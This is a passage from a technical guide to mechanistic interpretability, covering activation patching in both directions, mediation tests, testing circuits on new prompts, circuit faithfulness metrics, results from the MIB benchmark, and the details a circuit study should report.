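Testing many sites can also produce false positives by chance. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, so a 5% significance test on each would flag about ten even if none had an effect. The study instead flipped the signs of the scores at random 5,000 times, each time recording the largest average among the heads. A head counted as significant only if its real average exceeded 95% of these maxima.

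### Both directions, and a fixed mediator

Denoising and noising can give different results for connections as well as for components. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words.

We can restore the answer by denoising only two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. If we instead noise everything else, we must keep three connections clean to preserve the answer: those two and the one from the head to the neuron. Denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit that is enough to restore the answer, while noising shows everything the answer depends on.

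If the two directions give different results for a component, one way to find the cause is to patch the component again while holding a suspected mediator at its pre-patch value. If the effect disappears, it probably passed through the mediator.

The result of a mediation test depends on what replaces the mediator's output. In the study of ABA and ABB, adding a vector that represents the rule raised Gemma's accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. Setting the retrieval heads to zero then reduced it to 13%. This shows that the vector can't produce the answer without those heads. But zeroing removes the heads' entire output, including anything unrelated to the vector. Holding their outputs at the values from the run without the vector would have removed only their response to the vector.

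### Testing on new prompts

Researchers usually choose sites for their large effects on some set of prompts, so the effects measured on that set are too high on average. Testing those same sites on new prompts corrects for this, but prompts can be new in several ways.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested several of them in Pythia-410M. Their prompts contained 200 letters, each B or C. They measured how the logit difference between two arbitrary words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. For each of four ways of ordering the letters, they searched for a set of up to 12 heads. They scored each set as a group by how much of the effect disappeared when they zeroed the heads and how well patching in both directions reproduced it.

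- **New counts.** When the number of Bs changed, zeroing the chosen heads still removed 61% to 84% of the effect, depending on the order of the letters.
- **A new order.** Sets of eight heads chosen for one order scored between −0.84 and 0.89 on another. A perfect patch scores 1, and a negative score means that the patched model was further from the target than it would have been with no patch.
- **A new task.** The model read sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. Zeroing eight heads chosen only on letter prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

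The same heads can therefore pass one test and fail another. Even a separate batch of prompts may repeat earlier ones. Li and colleagues point out that their selection and evaluation batches contained the same inputs for three of the four orders, because each count of Bs in those orders allows only one possible prompt.

### Testing a circuit by components or by connections

A circuit's score also depends on what the experimenter corrupts to test it. Wang and colleagues described their circuit for the name task as a set of connections, but tested it by corrupting whole components. They replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, and 87% of the logit difference remained. In that test, information could still pass between the circuit's heads through connections that the description doesn't include.

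Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test but replaced every connection outside the circuit, and the score rose substantially. When they also kept to the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the median was well over 100%, so the connections they replaced must have been reducing the logit difference. This last version matches the described circuit most closely, and its result suggests that the description leaves out part of what opposes the right answer.

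Other choices also changed the score:

- Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered it.
- Corrupting every token position, including those the circuit uses, lowered it.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt before averaging, instead of dividing one average by another, raised it.

Scores also varied widely between prompts, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit can therefore do much better or worse than the full model on many prompts, even with an average score of 87%.

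An experimenter can test a circuit in either direction, by restoring its components in a corrupted run or by corrupting everything else in a clean run. Corrupting everything else is the stricter test, because restored components can send clean information through connections outside the circuit.

The replacement values can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a small compiled model that outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each letter. Setting this connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same. The connection belongs in the circuit only if keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

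Earlier work compared ACDC's results with a circuit defined by setting activations to zero, although ACDC's own search replaced activations with values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly. They recommend corrupting connections to test a circuit made of connections, and corrupting specific token positions to test a circuit that specifies positions.

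### What the benchmark found

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared automated methods on four tasks and four language models. For a circuit $C$, a full model $N$ and a model with everything corrupted, $\varnothing$, they define

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. They measure $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The table shows the average distance between $f$ and 1, so 0 is a perfect score. The science questions come from the easy part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

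| Method | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Name task, Llama 3.1 8B | Science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Connections, exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Connections, gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Connections, averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Components, gradient | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
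| Components, averaged gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

Circuits made of connections scored much better than circuits made of components, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all its outgoing connections when measuring a circuit's size. If a head's query, key and value inputs count separately, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and a single head in layer 0 has 409 outgoing ones. That head alone would exceed a size limit of 1% of the connections.

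Mueller and colleagues scored single numbers in each component's output and counted each as a fraction of a component, to avoid empty circuits at the small sizes. The table therefore doesn't compare connections with whole heads. It shows that connections describe a small circuit more compactly, but patching a whole head is still just as informative about that head.

The benchmark also scores circuits by the average of $f$ itself, and those results are less uniform. On multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, component circuits found with averaged gradients scored 1.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.05 for connection circuits. But a circuit gets a higher score if it exceeds the full model, which it can do by leaving out whatever opposes the right answer. The distance of $f$ from 1 is therefore a better measure for a researcher who wants to explain everything the model does.

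Exact patching did not always find the best connections. In Qwen, it scored 0.49, far worse than the 0.02 from averaged gradients. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that exact patching measures the effect of each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when thousands of connections change together.

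The benchmark also has a private test set, where the name task uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The name-task scores of the methods in the table changed by at most 0.03 on this set. The circuits therefore don't depend on particular names, although the sentences still follow the same general pattern.

A separate part of the benchmark compares units within a single vector. The researchers tried to change which answer position Llama 3.1 8B had selected on the science questions. Directions trained for this purpose succeeded in 74% of cases on average across layers, and selected coordinates of the vector in 69%. Features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a vector as a few active features out of a large set, succeeded in 55%. These rates measure how well an experimenter can control the model through each unit, so the trained directions still need the checks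 for dormant directions.

### What a paper must report

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same methods. To repeat a patch, a reader needs to know at least the following.

| Detail | What to state |
|---|---|
| Site | The kind of value, the layer and how layers are numbered, the token position, and the head |
| Point in the computation | Before or after normalisation, position encoding or the output matrix |
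| Shared keys and values | Whether the patch changes one query head or the whole group |
| Replacement | Another prompt's value, an average (and over which prompts), zero or noise; and whether the patch replaces the old value or adds to it |
| Direction and set | Noising or denoising; one component, a group, or everything outside a circuit |
| Later components | Which ones recompute and which stay fixed |
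| Prompts | How the pairs were made, how many there were, and which ones the researchers excluded |
| Score | The formula, and whether averaging comes before or after division |
| Software | The library and version, the name of the patched point, and the numerical precision |

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* comes close to this standard. It names the exact point each patch replaces and states that all other heads, positions and MLPs run normally. It gives a formula for the token position and lists the numerical precision.

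The study also reports which prompts it excluded. Earlier work on the same circuit had kept only prompt pairs on which the model gave each correct answer a probability of at least 0.9. With few examples in the prompt, the smaller models rarely reached that level even when they answered correctly, so the study kept every pair that the model answered correctly. A reader who applied the older rule to the same prompts would average over a much smaller set.
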